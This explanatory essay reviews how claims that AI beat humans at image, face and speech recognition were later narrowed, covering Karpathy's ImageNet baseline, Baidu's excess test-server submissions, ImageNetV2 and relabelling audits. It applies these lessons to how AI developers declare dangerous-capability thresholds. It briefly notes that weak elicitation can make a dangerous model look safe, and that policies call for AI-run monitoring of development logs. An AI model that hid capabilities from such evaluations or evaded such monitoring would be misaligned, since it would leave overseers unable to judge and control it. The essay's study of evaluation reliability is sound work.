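# Revised claims of superhuman perception and what they teach about declaring dangerous AI capabilities

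## What a human-parity claim and a capability threshold each assert

A human-parity claim is a claim that an AI model's score on some test matches or beats that of particular people. Between 2014 and 2017, researchers made such claims for three perception tasks: naming the objects in photographs from ImageNet (a collection of about 14 million hand-labelled images), telling whether two photographs show the same face, and transcribing telephone calls. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) made the ImageNet claim and cited earlier work in which neural networks did about as well as people or better on traffic signs, handwritten digits and faces.

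Other researchers later revised these claims by measuring human performance again, finding mistakes in the answer key, testing the systems on different pictures and recordings, or breaking the results down by group. They rarely refuted a claim outright, but most claims held only for something narrower than the announcements suggested. Some claims that were doubtful at first became true as models improved.

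Only one of these results was actually withdrawn. *Deep Image* (Wu, Yan and colleagues, 2015) reported an ImageNet error of 4.58% for a system built at the Chinese company Baidu, and said that it exceeded human performance. ImageNet (2015) then notified entrants that the Baidu team had sent at least 200 entries to the test server through at least 30 accounts, when the rules allowed two a week. The team withdrew the paper over "a mistake related to ImageNet server submission". The other results still stand as measurements, and the dispute is over how much can be concluded from them.

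Since 2023 AI developers have also had to declare whether their models have dangerous capabilities. Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies publish lists of these capabilities and describe the stronger safeguards that each one requires. A capability threshold is the level of ability at which those safeguards are required. Like a parity claim, a decision about whether a model has crossed a threshold depends on tests, often a comparison with people, and an inference from the test to the world, so the perception cases are an obvious place to look for avoidable mistakes. But the facts that make a parity claim true are different from those that make a threshold decision correct.

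### The parts of a parity claim

In an invented example, a company builds a system that identifies garden birds in photographs, choosing from 200 species, and announces that it outperforms people. The test uses 1,000 photographs from a birdwatchers' website, and the answer key is the species names that the website's members gave them. Each photograph gets one answer, and the score is the share of answers that differ from the key. The people are three office volunteers who spent an afternoon learning the species and had ten seconds per photograph and no field guide. The system gets 60 photographs wrong, and the volunteers get 90 wrong on average. The human baseline is the 9% error rate of those three people under those conditions.

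The last component is the population to which the company extends the result, which it has not measured. The announcement is about "people" and "birds" in general, and these include expert birdwatchers and the birds in blurred phone photographs.

The verdict is fragile. Each row below changes one component of the original test and leaves the others alone.

| Change | System's error | People's error |
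|---|---|---|
| None (the test as announced) | 6% | 9% |
| People: experienced birdwatchers replace the volunteers | 6% | 3% |
| Conditions: the volunteers get a field guide and unlimited time | 6% | 5% |
| Answer key: an ornithologist corrects 40 wrong labels | 10% | 5% |
| Score: any of five guesses may match the key | 3% | 2% |
| Test data: photographs taken through kitchen windows at dusk | 22% | 14% |
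| Task: some birds are not on the list, and "none of these" is an allowed answer | 15% | 11% |

Mistakes in an answer key distort a comparison unless they change both sides' scores equally. In the answer-key row, correcting the key raises the system's errors from 60 to 100 and lowers the volunteers' from 90 to 50. The system had learned from labels on the same website, so it had picked up the members' mistakes. On all 40 mislabelled photographs, it gave the wrong name and was marked right, while the volunteers gave the right name and were marked wrong.

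Whether a model outperforms humans can depend on which person it is compared with. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, tested two trained people on samples of the ImageNet test images. One got 5.1% wrong and the other 12.0%. GoogLeNet, which won that year's competition, got 6.8% wrong on the first person's images and 5.8% on the second's, so it did worse than the first person and better than the second.

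The same components matter well outside perception. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a standard for reporting tests of dangerous chemical and biological abilities. A developer that follows it and uses a human baseline reports the number of participants, their qualifications, how they were recruited, their working conditions, and any differences between their test and the model's.

### The measures

Researchers usually report ImageNet results as top-5 error. Each image in the competition has only one label, drawn from 1,000 categories, even if it shows several objects. Russakovsky and colleagues give the example of a picture labelled "strawberry" that also contains an apple. Nothing in the picture indicates which fruit the label names. The organisers therefore allow five guesses per image and count an error only if all five are wrong.

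top-5 error = images for which none of the five guesses is the listed label ÷ all images

Top-1 error is the same fraction when only the most confident guess counts. Russakovsky and colleagues found that the two measures ranked the competing systems in the same order, and from 2012 the organisers used top-5 alone. The finding covered only machines, so it doesn't show that the two measures would also rank a machine and a person in the same order.

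For speech the usual measure is the word error rate. A scorer lines up the machine's transcript with a reference transcript, in whatever way needs the fewest corrections, and counts three kinds of mistake: substituted words (S), deleted words (D) and inserted words (I). With N words in the reference,

word error rate = (S + D + I) ÷ N

Suppose the ten-word reference is "we should meet at the station before nine on Friday", and the machine produces "we should meet at station before five on a Friday". It has deleted "the", substituted "five" for "nine" and inserted "a". Three mistakes in ten words give an error rate of 30%. Because insertions count, the rate can go above 100%. Every mistake counts equally, although the missing "the" is harmless here and the wrong hour means a missed train.

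Measuring face recognition accuracy takes two rates, because a system can miss a true match or report a false one. The system compares two photographs, computes a similarity score, and reports a match if the score is above a level the operator chooses, called the match setting. The true positive rate is the share of same-person pairs that the system reports as matches. The false positive rate is the share of different-person pairs that it wrongly reports as matches. Raising the match setting lowers both, so neither rate means much without the other. For example, a hypothetical system might catch 98% of same-person pairs at a setting of 0.6 and wrongly match one different-person pair in 1,000. At 0.8, it might catch only 90% but wrongly match one in 100,000. Searching a million photographs of strangers at the lower setting would return about 1,000 wrong people.

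All these figures are estimates from a sample, and a confidence interval shows how much they could have been affected by chance in the sampling. A 95% interval comes from a procedure that, over many repeated samples, would capture the true value 95% of the time. Russakovsky and colleagues computed intervals for ImageNet entries with a method called the bootstrap. A computer draws 100,000 images at random from the 100,000 test images, putting each one back after drawing it, so that some appear more than once and others not at all. It scores the model on that set and repeats the process many times. The interval is the range left after discarding the most extreme results at both ends. GoogLeNet's error of 6.66% had a 99.9% interval of 6.40% to 6.92%.

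A confidence interval narrows with the square root of the sample size. The 5.1% human error rate was measured on 1,500 images, so its interval is about eight times as wide as the interval for a similar error rate measured on the full test set. That interval accounts only for chance in which images were sampled. A baseline from one person is also uncertain because other people might have scored differently, and adding more images would not reduce that uncertainty.

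The remaining term, distribution shift, means a difference between the data on which developers trained or tested a model and the data it receives later. A speech recogniser trained on people reading newspapers aloud undergoes such a shift when somebody speaks to it over a running tap. The noise makes listening harder for people too, so a drop in the machine's score overturns a parity claim only if it is larger than the drop in people's scores, as it was for the bird system at dusk.

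### What a capability threshold is for

Safeguards cost money and get in the way of legitimate users, so a developer has reason not to put the heaviest ones on every model. But waiting for a disaster before adding them would defeat their purpose. With a capability threshold, the developer decides which safeguards a level of capability requires before a particular product is waiting for release. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, of September 2023, used such thresholds. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation GovAI, recounts that the policy paired levels of capability with the protections needed to keep catastrophic risk acceptable, and that the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put the protections in place before the next level. GovAI adds that company frameworks of this kind have served as a foundation for law in California, New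 York and the European Union.

The safeguards required after a model crosses a capability threshold depend on the danger. If a model could significantly help people with basic technical training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) calls for filters on dangerous requests, controls on who may bypass them, payments to outsiders who find ways around them, and security against theft of the model. If a model could automate AI research, the policy calls for much more, including logs of all critical development work, which AI systems search for signs of trouble.

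What these rules commit the company to has also changed. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. In version 3.4, the company separates what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it cannot commit to following the recommendations unilaterally. It argues that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. A statement that a model has crossed a threshold therefore describes the model, and what the company must do in response depends on the policy in force.

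### Human performance, uplift and effects

Some capability thresholds resemble parity claims. Anthropic counts its threshold for automated AI research as met if its models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at no more than about five times the cost. This threshold compares the models with a particular workforce on its whole job, for which no answer key exists.

Other thresholds concern uplift, which is how much better people do a task with the model than with the other resources available to them. The rule on known chemical and biological weapons is of this type because it concerns help to people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree. Anthropic's rule on novel weapons mixes the two approaches. It concerns whether a model can substitute for scarce experts, meaning that a well-funded team could use it to do work for which they would otherwise have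 to recruit one of a few hundred world-leading specialists. "Otherwise" means, for instance, with access to only the best AI models of 2023. Fixing a date matters because a developer that compared each new model only with the previous one could find a small gain every time and never notice the total.

Parity and uplift can each occur without the other. In a hypothetical planning task, experts might succeed 60% of the time, the model alone 40%, beginners with textbooks and a search engine 5%, and beginners with the model 30%. The model would be well short of the experts, but beginners would succeed six times as often with it as with textbooks and a search engine. In another field, the model might beat every expert on a written exam and still give beginners no uplift, because what they lack is manual skill.

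A threshold can also refer to effects in the world. The second way to meet Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is a doubling of the pace of AI progress, which Anthropic defines as one year bringing as much progress as two would have at the earlier rate. If a normal year multiplies effective computing power by nine, the doubled year multiplies it by 81. Automation, as opposed to extra staff or hardware, must also be a plausible cause of much of the change. Examining a single model could not show whether these conditions are met, and a doubling that the company expects counts as well as one it has observed. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes a November 2026 filing in which Anthropic declared the threshold met based on expected future models.

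OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from September 2026, describes a model with "Critical" cybersecurity ability as one that, with the right tools and access, can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. This threshold doesn't involve comparing the model's scores with people's. Anthropic's threshold for sabotage by AI systems depends partly on how heavily an organisation relies on a system and what it lets the system access, so the same model could meet the threshold at one company but not at another.

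The burden of proof differs too. To show parity, a research team needs only one version of its system to score well enough. To show that a model is below a threshold, a developer has to argue that no one could get better performance from it with better prompts, extra tools, further training or many repeated attempts. This is called elicitation, and when testers do it badly, a dangerous model can look safe. Anthropic concedes that it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. A developer that cannot rule out a crossing may apply the safeguards anyway, which is called precautionary activation. In doing so, the developer claims much less than it would by finding that the model has the dangerous ability.

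## The 2015 claims that machines beat people on ImageNet

The claims of 2015 that machines had beaten people at ImageNet all used the same human baseline, an error rate of 5.1%, and one man supplied it. Russakovsky and colleagues call him annotator A1. He was Andrej Karpathy, who worked in the Stanford laboratory that ran the competition. Karpathy (2014), in *What I learned from competing against a ConvNet on ImageNet*, describes how he came to take the test himself. (A ConvNet, or convolutional network, is the kind of neural network that the leading entrants used.)

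### One annotator and 1,500 photographs

People get some ImageNet pictures wrong even though people wrote the answer key, because writing the key was easier than taking the test. To fill the category "Border terrier", for example, the organisers searched the web for that name and paid workers to say whether each picture showed that breed. Somebody taking the test sees a picture with no name attached and has to choose among 1,000 categories, including more than 120 kinds of dog.

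Karpathy built a web page for the human test. It showed one picture beside the full list of categories, with related ones, such as motor vehicles, grouped together. Each category name had a row of 13 example pictures from the training set. The labeller could scroll through the list or search it by text, and clicked on up to five categories.

He hadn't planned to do most of the labelling himself. He thought of hiring workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and then of paying undergraduates. But the task was extremely hard even for friends in the lab who had worked with these categories for a while. He held a labelling session for his colleagues, and then used GoogLeNet's predictions to cut the list from 1,000 categories to about 100. People still missed categories, and some got 13–15% of the pictures wrong.

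So he trained himself on 500 images from the validation set, a separate set of labelled pictures that entrants use to check their models. He then labelled 1,500 test images at about one a minute, which took some 25 hours. Many pictures took moments, but a dog, bird or monkey could take several minutes. He said he enjoyed only about the first 200. He persuaded one colleague, annotator A2, to spend a few hours labelling too. A2 practised on 100 images and then labelled 258.

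Of the 1,500 images Karpathy labelled, he and GoogLeNet were both right on 1,352 and both wrong on 30. Karpathy alone was right on 72, and GoogLeNet alone on 46. Karpathy therefore made 76 mistakes (5.1%) and GoogLeNet made 102 (6.8%). Russakovsky and colleagues calculated that if the two were equally accurate, a gap this large in his favour would turn up about 2.2% of the time. Their method treats the two scores as if they came from separate sets of images. A test that uses only the 118 images that just one of them got right gives a probability of about 1%, so the evidence that Karpathy beat the best system of 2014 is a little stronger than they reported.

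Russakovsky and colleagues used the 204 images that both Karpathy and A2 had labeled to estimate how well people might do at their best. They imagined an "optimistic" annotator who gets an image right whenever either of the two did. This annotator would miss only five images, an error rate of 2.4%, while GoogLeNet got 4.9% of the same images wrong. The comparison favors people, because the pair had up to ten guesses between them and GoogLeNet had five. The 2.4% figure also rests on only five images, two of which the researchers thought were mislabeled, and chance alone would allow a true rate from about 1% to 6%. Still, A2 avoided 6 of Karpathy's 11 mistakes on these images, so people who pooled their answers could probably do better than 5.1%.

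Russakovsky and colleagues then went through the mistakes by hand. The table shows their count for each main type of error, with a dash where they gave no count.

| Source of the mistake | Karpathy (76 mistakes) | GoogLeNet (102 mistakes) |
|---|---|---|
| Telling apart similar breeds or species | 28 | 7 |
| Not realising that the category was on the list | 18 | – |
| Several listed objects in one picture | 12 | 24 |
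| Wrong label in the answer key | about 5 | about 5 |
| Too few example pictures of the category | 4 | – |
| Very small or thin object | 0 | 22 |
| Photograph altered with a colour filter | 0 | 13 |
| Painting, toy, statue or other abstract form | 0 | 6 |

People and GoogLeNet had trouble with different pictures. GoogLeNet often failed because an object was small or thin, but Karpathy never did. A person who sees a few feathers near a hand can work out that the hand is holding a quill. Karpathy's most common mistake was picking the wrong breed or species.

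At least 18 of Karpathy's mistakes had little to do with eyesight. He didn't think of the correct category, though it is usually obvious that such a label fits once someone points it out. Without those mistakes, his error rate would have been 3.9%, and without the breed and species mistakes as well, 2.0%. He later estimated that a group of very dedicated experts might get down to 3%, with about 2% as an optimistic limit.

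### How 5.1% became "human-level performance"

In September 2014 a person was still ahead of the best models, but Russakovsky and colleagues predicted that people would soon need significant effort, expertise and time to beat them. Five months later, He and colleagues at Microsoft combined six networks and reported an error rate of 4.94% on the full test set of 100,000 images. Their best single network had an error rate of 5.71% on the validation images, which is worse than Karpathy's score.

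The paper's subtitle is *Surpassing Human-Level Performance on ImageNet Classification*. In the body, He and colleagues explain that the human figure came from one well-trained annotator and a sample of the test images. The abstract gives "human-level performance" as 5.1% without these details.

"Delving Deep into Rectifiers" also cautioned that its result did not mean machines were better than people at recognising objects in general, because machines still made obvious mistakes on everyday objects that are trivial for people. The system's accuracy varied widely by category. It made no mistakes in 113 of the 1,000 categories, but it got 49% of the letter openers wrong, 38% of the spotlights and 36% of the restaurants. For one picture labelled "restaurant", its five guesses were goblet, plate, candle, red wine and dining table. Some of these are reasonable descriptions of a restaurant photograph,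 but all five counted as wrong. The system could also name a coucal (a bird) and a komondor (a dog), which most people can't. Much of its advantage probably came from the fine distinctions on which Karpathy had made the most mistakes.

Microsoft's publicity repeated the caveat but weakened it. In *Microsoft Researchers’ Algorithm Sets ImageNet Challenge Milestone*, Eckel announced that the system had "eclipsed the abilities of people" at classifying the ImageNet objects. Eckel also quoted the researchers' denial, but began that passage by describing the algorithm as "eclipsing human understanding". Jian Sun, one of the researchers, was more careful in the same announcement. Sun said that people have no trouble telling a sheep from a cow and computers sometimes struggle with it, but that computers are better at telling breeds of sheep apart.

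Accounts further from the source omitted that the 5.1% error rate came from a single annotator, Karpathy. AIwire's *Ex-Baidu Researcher Ren Wu Denies Wrongdoing* attributes it to "humans" and concludes that the latest systems recognise images better than people do. Even the web page on which Karpathy let visitors try the test credited the figure to "our best annotators".

Karpathy objected to this use of his score. On 14 February 2015, after several systems had beaten it, he added a note to his post. He wrote that human accuracy is a curve rather than a single point, because people make fewer mistakes when they have more expertise or put in more effort. His own error rate of 5.1% was one point on that curve, and the rates of his less patient colleagues, which were as high as 15%, were further along it.

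### A margin of two photographs

He and colleagues' system led the human figure by 5.1 − 4.94 = 0.16 percentage points. Whether that is a lot depends on how precisely 1,500 images can measure an error rate. The usual yardstick is the standard error, which is roughly how far a sample's error rate tends to fall from the rate on an unlimited supply of similar images. For an error rate p measured on n images,

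standard error = √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

With p = 0.051 and n = 1,500, the standard error is 0.0057, or 0.57 percentage points. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors each way, and an exact calculation gives a range of roughly 4.0% to 6.3%.

The claimed margin is less than a third of one standard error. If Karpathy and the Microsoft system had been equally accurate in the long run, chance would have put the system ahead by at least this much about two times in five. Karpathy made 76 mistakes. If he had made 74, his error rate would have been 4.93%, lower than the system's.

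Labelling more images could have narrowed the interval, but even if the machine's error rate were known exactly, Karpathy would have needed about 73,000 images to show that a gap of 0.16 points was more than luck. At one a minute, that is about 1,200 hours of work. AIwire lists two other record scores from that spring, 4.8% from Google in February and 4.58% from Baidu in May, and both are also inside the interval around Karpathy's result. There was fairly good evidence that he had beaten the best system of 2014, but not enough to show who was ahead in the spring of 2015.

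The differences between people were larger still. A2's 12.0% error rate was 6.9 points worse than Karpathy's, a gap more than forty times the claimed margin. On the 204 images they both labeled, Karpathy made 11 mistakes and A2 made 24, so harder images don't fully explain the gap. But A2 had only a fifth of the practice, and two people are too few to separate the effect of practice from that of talent or patience.

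This evidence counts against the 2015 claims only if "people" means trained people. Karpathy's colleagues knew the categories better than almost anyone, yet those who got 13–15% wrong did far worse than GoogLeNet did in 2014, even with a shortlist of categories that GoogLeNet had helped make. Karpathy doesn't say how many images they labelled, so the figure is rough, but the gap is wide. A claim about ordinary people with little practice was therefore probably true before He and colleagues made it. Nobody had measured the best that people can do, but Karpathy guessed an error rate of 2–3%, well below that of every machine at the time. *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* later tested five trained people and found that only models from 2020 matched the best of them.

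### The Baidu entries

Baidu began 2015 with an error rate of 5.98%, higher than Karpathy's. On 11 May, after Microsoft and Google had both achieved lower error rates than his, Wu and colleagues posted a new version of their paper reporting 4.58%. Three days later, the competition's organisers noticed something wrong in their test server's records.

ImageNet's organisers keep the labels of the test images secret. Entrants send a file of predictions to a server, which returns a score. In their first notice of 19 May, which didn't name Baidu's team, the organisers recalled that the server's web page carried the rule "Please note that you cannot make more than 2 submissions per week". That limit would have allowed about 48 submissions from 28 November to 13 May, but Baidu's team made at least 200, including more than 40 in five days in March.

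The organisers' ruling was quite narrow. According to ImageNet's second notice, of 2 June, they told the team on 22 May that its results were "not directly comparable" with other people's. They also asked the team to stay out of the challenge and off the server for 12 months, including for the challenge's other tasks, because these share some of the images. They did not say that 4.58% was false or publish a corrected figure. They said they would not work with any team to interpret its results, because they wanted to stay neutral.

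Ren Wu, who led the team, apologised for "this mistake" in a message that the organisers passed on. A similar note in the paper, which VentureBeat reproduced, included a promise of new procedures to prevent a repetition. Baidu held an inquiry, found that Wu had directed junior engineers to exceed the limit, and dismissed him. Baidu's letter to its staff, signed by its research head Andrew Ng, also listed some mitigating facts: junior engineers had heard rumours that other organisations used several accounts, the rules were somewhat ambiguous, and the team, which built computer systems and had little background in vision, didn't understand the danger of overfitting (tuning a model so closely to particular data that its score overstates how well it works on other data).

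Wu then denied that the team had broken any rule. He read "you" in the rule as meaning each person, which would have allowed five authors, at two entries a week each, about 260 entries over the project. The team had made about 200. He told AIwire that the cheating accusation was baseless and that he had apologised because his managers asked him to.

The rule could be read as a limit per person, but the record fits that reading badly. Five people with two entries a week each would have needed only five accounts, and the organisers found at least 30. The team also made 40 entries in five days, far more than the ten a week that this reading would allow, and Wu conceded that it had gone over ten on two occasions. *A Look into Machine Learning's First Cheating Scandal* adds that a limit per person would reward teams for listing more members, and that Baidu's team submitted more entries than all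 the others combined. The post concludes that the overfitting was deliberate.

Others thought that went too far. The machine learning researcher Neil Lawrence, in an update to The Conversation's *AI 'cheating' scandal makes computer science sound like a sport* (2015), found Wu's explanation plausible. He argued that looking at the test scores four times too often to learn about a model is a lesser fault than doing it to game the competition. He suggested that an analysis of the full submission record might show which had happened, and said that Baidu should publish any further findings from its inquiry. The number of entries shows that the team broke the rule as the organisers understood it, but it can't show what the team intended.

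In a version dated 1 June, Wu and colleagues removed the ImageNet error rate from the abstract and claimed "excellent results" on several tests. On 6 July they withdrew the whole paper, including results on other tests that the organisers' ruling did not concern. No one withdrew the broader claim that machines had beaten the human error rate, because Microsoft's and Google's scores did not depend on Baidu's.

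### How much repeated testing flatters a score

A score from the test server depends on both how good a system is and how lucky it was on those particular 100,000 images. By the formula above, the standard error of a score near 4.58% is about 0.07 points, which is small for a single entry. But a team that submits many entries and reports the best one is partly selecting for luck.

Suppose a team submits 200 equally good systems. If chance affects each score independently, the best score will on average beat the systems' true error rate by 2.75 standard errors, or about 0.18 points. Real entries from one team tend to make mistakes on the same images, so their scores rise and fall together, and choosing the best one gains less. The last column of the table assumes that three quarters of the variance in a team's scores is shared, which halves the gain.

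| Number of entries | Average gain of the best entry, luck independent | Average gain, luck mostly shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.10 points | 0.05 points |
| 48 (two a week over the period) | 0.15 points | 0.07 points |
| 200 | 0.18 points | 0.09 points |

These amounts are small, but so were the differences between the leading systems. A gain of 0.18 points is most of Baidu's lead over Google and slightly more than He and colleagues' lead over Karpathy. Adding it back to Baidu's 4.58% error rate would still leave Baidu below Karpathy's 5.1%.

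The third row is awkward for the organisers, since a team that kept to their limit could have gained 0.15 points by picking lucky entries. If that were the only problem, Baidu would have gained about 0.03 points from its extra 150 or so entries.

The extra entries could have improved Baidu's result by more than 0.18 points, because a team doesn't have to choose its entries in advance. It can look at each score, keep the changes that helped and build the next system on them, so that the design gradually adapts to the test images. ImageNet's organisers gave this as one of their reasons for limiting entries. *A Look into Machine Learning's First Cheating Scandal* takes the tight clusters of entries before Baidu's best score as a sign of such tuning, though it relies only on the organisers' public graph. Measuring the gain from tuning would have required testing Baidu's system on new photographs,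 collected and labelled in the same way, that had not been used to develop it.

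## Retesting people and models on ImageNet

Four years after the Baidu affair, researchers at Berkeley collected new photographs of the kind that could have settled it. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) repeated the original procedure for building ImageNet as closely as they could, then tested dozens of existing models on the new images to find out whether years of competition on one set of images had led to overfitting. A year later, a group that included some of the same researchers tested people on the new images as well.

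### A second set of test images

Recht and colleagues went back to Flickr, the photo-sharing website, and considered only photographs from about the same period as the originals. Workers on Mechanical Turk saw grids of 48 pictures with the definition of one category and clicked on the pictures that belonged to it. At least ten workers judged each picture, and the share who clicked on it is its selection frequency. The grids also included some original ImageNet pictures, to measure their selection frequencies too. To make ImageNetV2, the researchers chose ten new pictures for each of the 1,000 categories, 10,000 in all, matching the spread of selection frequencies among the originals, and removed wrong labels by hand.

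The models' top-1 accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on it. The best model dropped from 83% to 72%, and its top-5 accuracy dropped from 96% to 90%, a loss equal to about five years of progress.

If tuning to the old images had caused the drop, the newest models should have lost the most, since their designers had the longest history of scores to learn from. The opposite happened. To a good approximation,

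new top-1 accuracy = 1.11 × old top-1 accuracy − 20.2

so a model that scored 60% on the old images would lose 13.6 points, and one that scored 80% would lose 11.4. The ranking of the models hardly changed either. This is good evidence that progress on ImageNet was real, although tuning that cost every model the same amount would leave no trace in the formula. It also concerns the field as a whole and can't clear any one team.

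Recht and colleagues got very different results when they chose other pictures from the same pool. All three versions below contain correctly labelled photographs.

| How the researchers chose the pictures | Average selection frequency | Change in top-1 accuracy | Change in top-5 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching the old pictures (ImageNetV2) | 73% | −11.8 points | −8.2 points |
| Any that at least 70% of workers had clicked on | 85% | −3.2 points | −1.2 points |
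| The ten with the most clicks in each category | 93% | +2.1 points | +1.8 points |

The choice of pictures moved top-5 accuracy by 10 points, about sixty times the margin by which He and colleagues' system beat Karpathy.

Most of the drop on ImageNetV2 had a statistical cause. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) pointed out that ten workers give only a rough estimate of selection frequency. If eight of ten select a picture, it may be one that 80% of all workers would choose, or a poorer picture shown to unusually lenient workers. Poor pictures are common among raw search results, so many of the new pictures with high scores were worse than their scores suggested. The old pictures had already passed one such vote, so fewer of them were poor. Matching the two sets on measured frequency therefore made the new set harder.

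Engstrom and colleagues had 40 workers judge again whether each picture matched its label. On average, 85.2% of workers said yes for the old pictures and 80.7% for the new ones. After correcting for this difference, the researchers could not explain 3.6 points (±1.5) of the original 11.7-point drop in model accuracy.

ImageNetV2 is a harder test than Recht and colleagues intended. That alone doesn't change how models compare with people, who might find the new pictures harder too.

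### Five people and 2,000 photographs

*Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, by Vaishaal Shankar and colleagues, reported the results for people in 2020. The experiment took about a year and began with fixing the scoring. Top-5 scoring allows for pictures that show several objects, but it makes other pictures too easy. ImageNet has five categories of turtle, so anyone who sees a turtle can get the answer right by listing all five.

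Shankar and colleagues allowed a picture to have several correct labels and measured multi-label accuracy, which counts a single guess as right if it matches any of them. To build the new answer key, three of the researchers, labellers A, B and C, collected the top guesses of 72 models on 40,683 pictures from the old and new sets. They spent three months judging 182,597 distinct guesses right or wrong, with help on the hardest dog breeds from a dog-show judge with 20 years' experience. They found more than one correct label for 18.2% of the old pictures. For the typical model, multi-label accuracy was 8.9 points higher than top-1 accuracy and 7.4 points lower than top-5.

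A, B and C then stayed away from the pictures for six months. In October 2019 two people who had never seen them, D and E, joined the team, and all five practised for about two months on 3,000 other ImageNet pictures. The training targeted the mistakes Karpathy had made in 2014. The labellers practised on groups of similar categories, such as terriers, monkeys and insects, and got immediate feedback. They could browse a tree of all the categories, which reminded them what categories existed, and they had 100 example pictures of each, compared with Karpathy's 13. They also wrote a guide to 431 of the categories.

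The researchers shuffled together 1,000 old pictures and 1,000 from ImageNetV2, and each person labelled all 2,000 within 28 days. The median time per picture was 26 seconds, but a few took as long as 40 minutes. The typical labeller spent 36 hours in total, or about 65 seconds per picture on average. Afterwards, all five reviewed the answers for correctness. They could not look up their own answers, and the researchers mixed the models' guesses in with the people's.

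The table compares the five people with FixRes, the study's most accurate model, which was trained on a billion Instagram pictures. The last two columns cover only the 590 categories of inanimate objects.

| | Old pictures | ImageNetV2 | Old pictures, objects only | ImageNetV2, objects only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FixRes | 95.5% | 89.6% | 95.0% | 89.1% |
| Person A | 91.9% | 91.1% | 97.0% | 96.7% |
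| Person B | 94.7% | 93.9% | 98.3% | 97.8% |
| Person C | 96.2% | 96.7% | 99.1% | 99.8% |
| Person D | 95.7% | 94.8% | 98.8% | 98.4% |
| Person E | 97.3% | 96.5% | 98.8% | 97.0% |

On the original ImageNet images, FixRes beat two of the five people and lost to three. On ImageNetV2 it lost to all five, because its error rate more than doubled while theirs barely changed. Engstrom and colleagues were right that the new images were harder, but the extra difficulty affected the models and not these people.

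Even the least accurate person classified objects better than FixRes did on both sets. People made most of their mistakes on animals. All five people got the same ten pictures wrong, nine of dogs and one of a monkey. All 72 models got the same 27 pictures wrong, 19 of which showed objects, including a cup, a nail and a spotlight.

The models of early 2015 scored 3 to 9 points lower on multi-label accuracy than the five people in the study. If "human-level" means the level of a well-trained, patient person, the 2015 claim by He and colleagues was about five years early.

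### How sure the result is

The confidence intervals for E and FixRes on the old pictures overlap: 96.0% to 98.2% for E, and 94.0% to 96.7% for FixRes. But E and FixRes labelled the same pictures, so a better comparison uses only those that just one of them got right, as with Karpathy and GoogLeNet. McNemar's test does this. It counts b, the pictures that only E got right, and c, the pictures that only FixRes got right. If the two were equally accurate, each of these pictures would be as likely to favour one as the other, like the toss of a coin. When c is the smaller number, the exact version of the test gives

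p = 2 × the chance of at most c heads in b + c tosses of a fair coin

Shankar and colleagues report p = 0.037. A split of 42 to 24 would fit both this p-value and the two scores. If the labellers were equally accurate, a split at least that uneven would occur about 4% of the time.

This evidence is weaker than it looks because E was the best of five people, so luck may have helped, as with the best of Baidu's entries. A standard correction for five comparisons multiplies the p-value by five, to about 0.19. The best person and the best model of 2020 were roughly level on the old pictures. The result on ImageNetV2 is much firmer, because McNemar's test gives p = 0.0002 for B against FixRes, and B was only the fourth best of the five people there.

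The design has weaknesses that no significance test can fix. The labellers were the study's own authors and knew what it was testing. They also wrote the guide to the categories and then judged which answers were correct, so the answer key probably matches their understanding of the categories more closely than a key made by someone else would.

A, B and C had seen the test pictures and their labels during the first round of work. But memory can't explain much of the result, because D and E had never seen the pictures and still beat FixRes by 5 and 7 points on ImageNetV2.

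The scores are also weak evidence about ordinary people, few of whom would practise for two months and then spend 36 hours labelling photographs. Shankar and colleagues say the effort made it hard to recruit anyone else. They also think longer training could raise human scores further, so even E's 97.3% may not be the best people can do.

### Mistakes in the answer key

In the same period, Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues relabelled ImageNet's validation set of 50,000 pictures for *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020). They used a group of models to propose labels, and kept the original label wherever all the models agreed with it. Five paid raters then checked the proposals for the other 24,889 pictures. Judged by the new labels, the original labels were right on 90.0% of the pictures, while two models of the time scored slightly above 90.5%.

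Some of the models' apparent skill came from learning patterns in the answer key. More than three quarters of the pictures labelled "desktop computer" also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk, which are categories too. Picking one of the correct labels at random would match the key about 30% of the time. Two leading models matched it 71% of the time, because they had learned from the training data which of several correct labels is usually in the key. This matters most when only one guess counts, so it probably helped the models less in 2015, when they had five.

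In *From ImageNet to Image Classification*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2020) traced many of these problems to the way ImageNet's workers had checked labels, one proposed label at a time and without knowing the other categories. They had people choose among several candidate labels for each of 10,000 pictures. They found 2,156 pictures with objects from more than one category, and in 650 of those, most people chose a different main object from the one ImageNet had labeled. The raters had no special training, and their choice of main object matched ImageNet's label on only about 80% of all the pictures, even though the right label was in the short list they chose from.

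Estimates of outright errors vary with the method. *When does dough become a bagel?* (Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues, 2022) cites an error rate of 5.83% from Northcutt and colleagues, who used an algorithm to flag suspicious labels and crowd workers to review them. For the newest audit, *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) relabelled 31,250 pictures from 625 categories, leaving out most of the animals that only experts can tell apart. In 9.6% of the pictures, the original label was not among the new ones, and in another 4.3%, none of ImageNet's categories fitted.

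Correcting the key helped some models far more than others. GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, rose from 76.4% to 82.4%. EVA-02, a specialised classifier trained on ImageNet's own labels, fell from 90.1% to 90.0%. EVA-02 had probably learned some of the key's mistakes, as the system did in the invented bird test. Kisel and colleagues did not measure human accuracy, so we can't tell from their figures how much the old key lowered people's scores.

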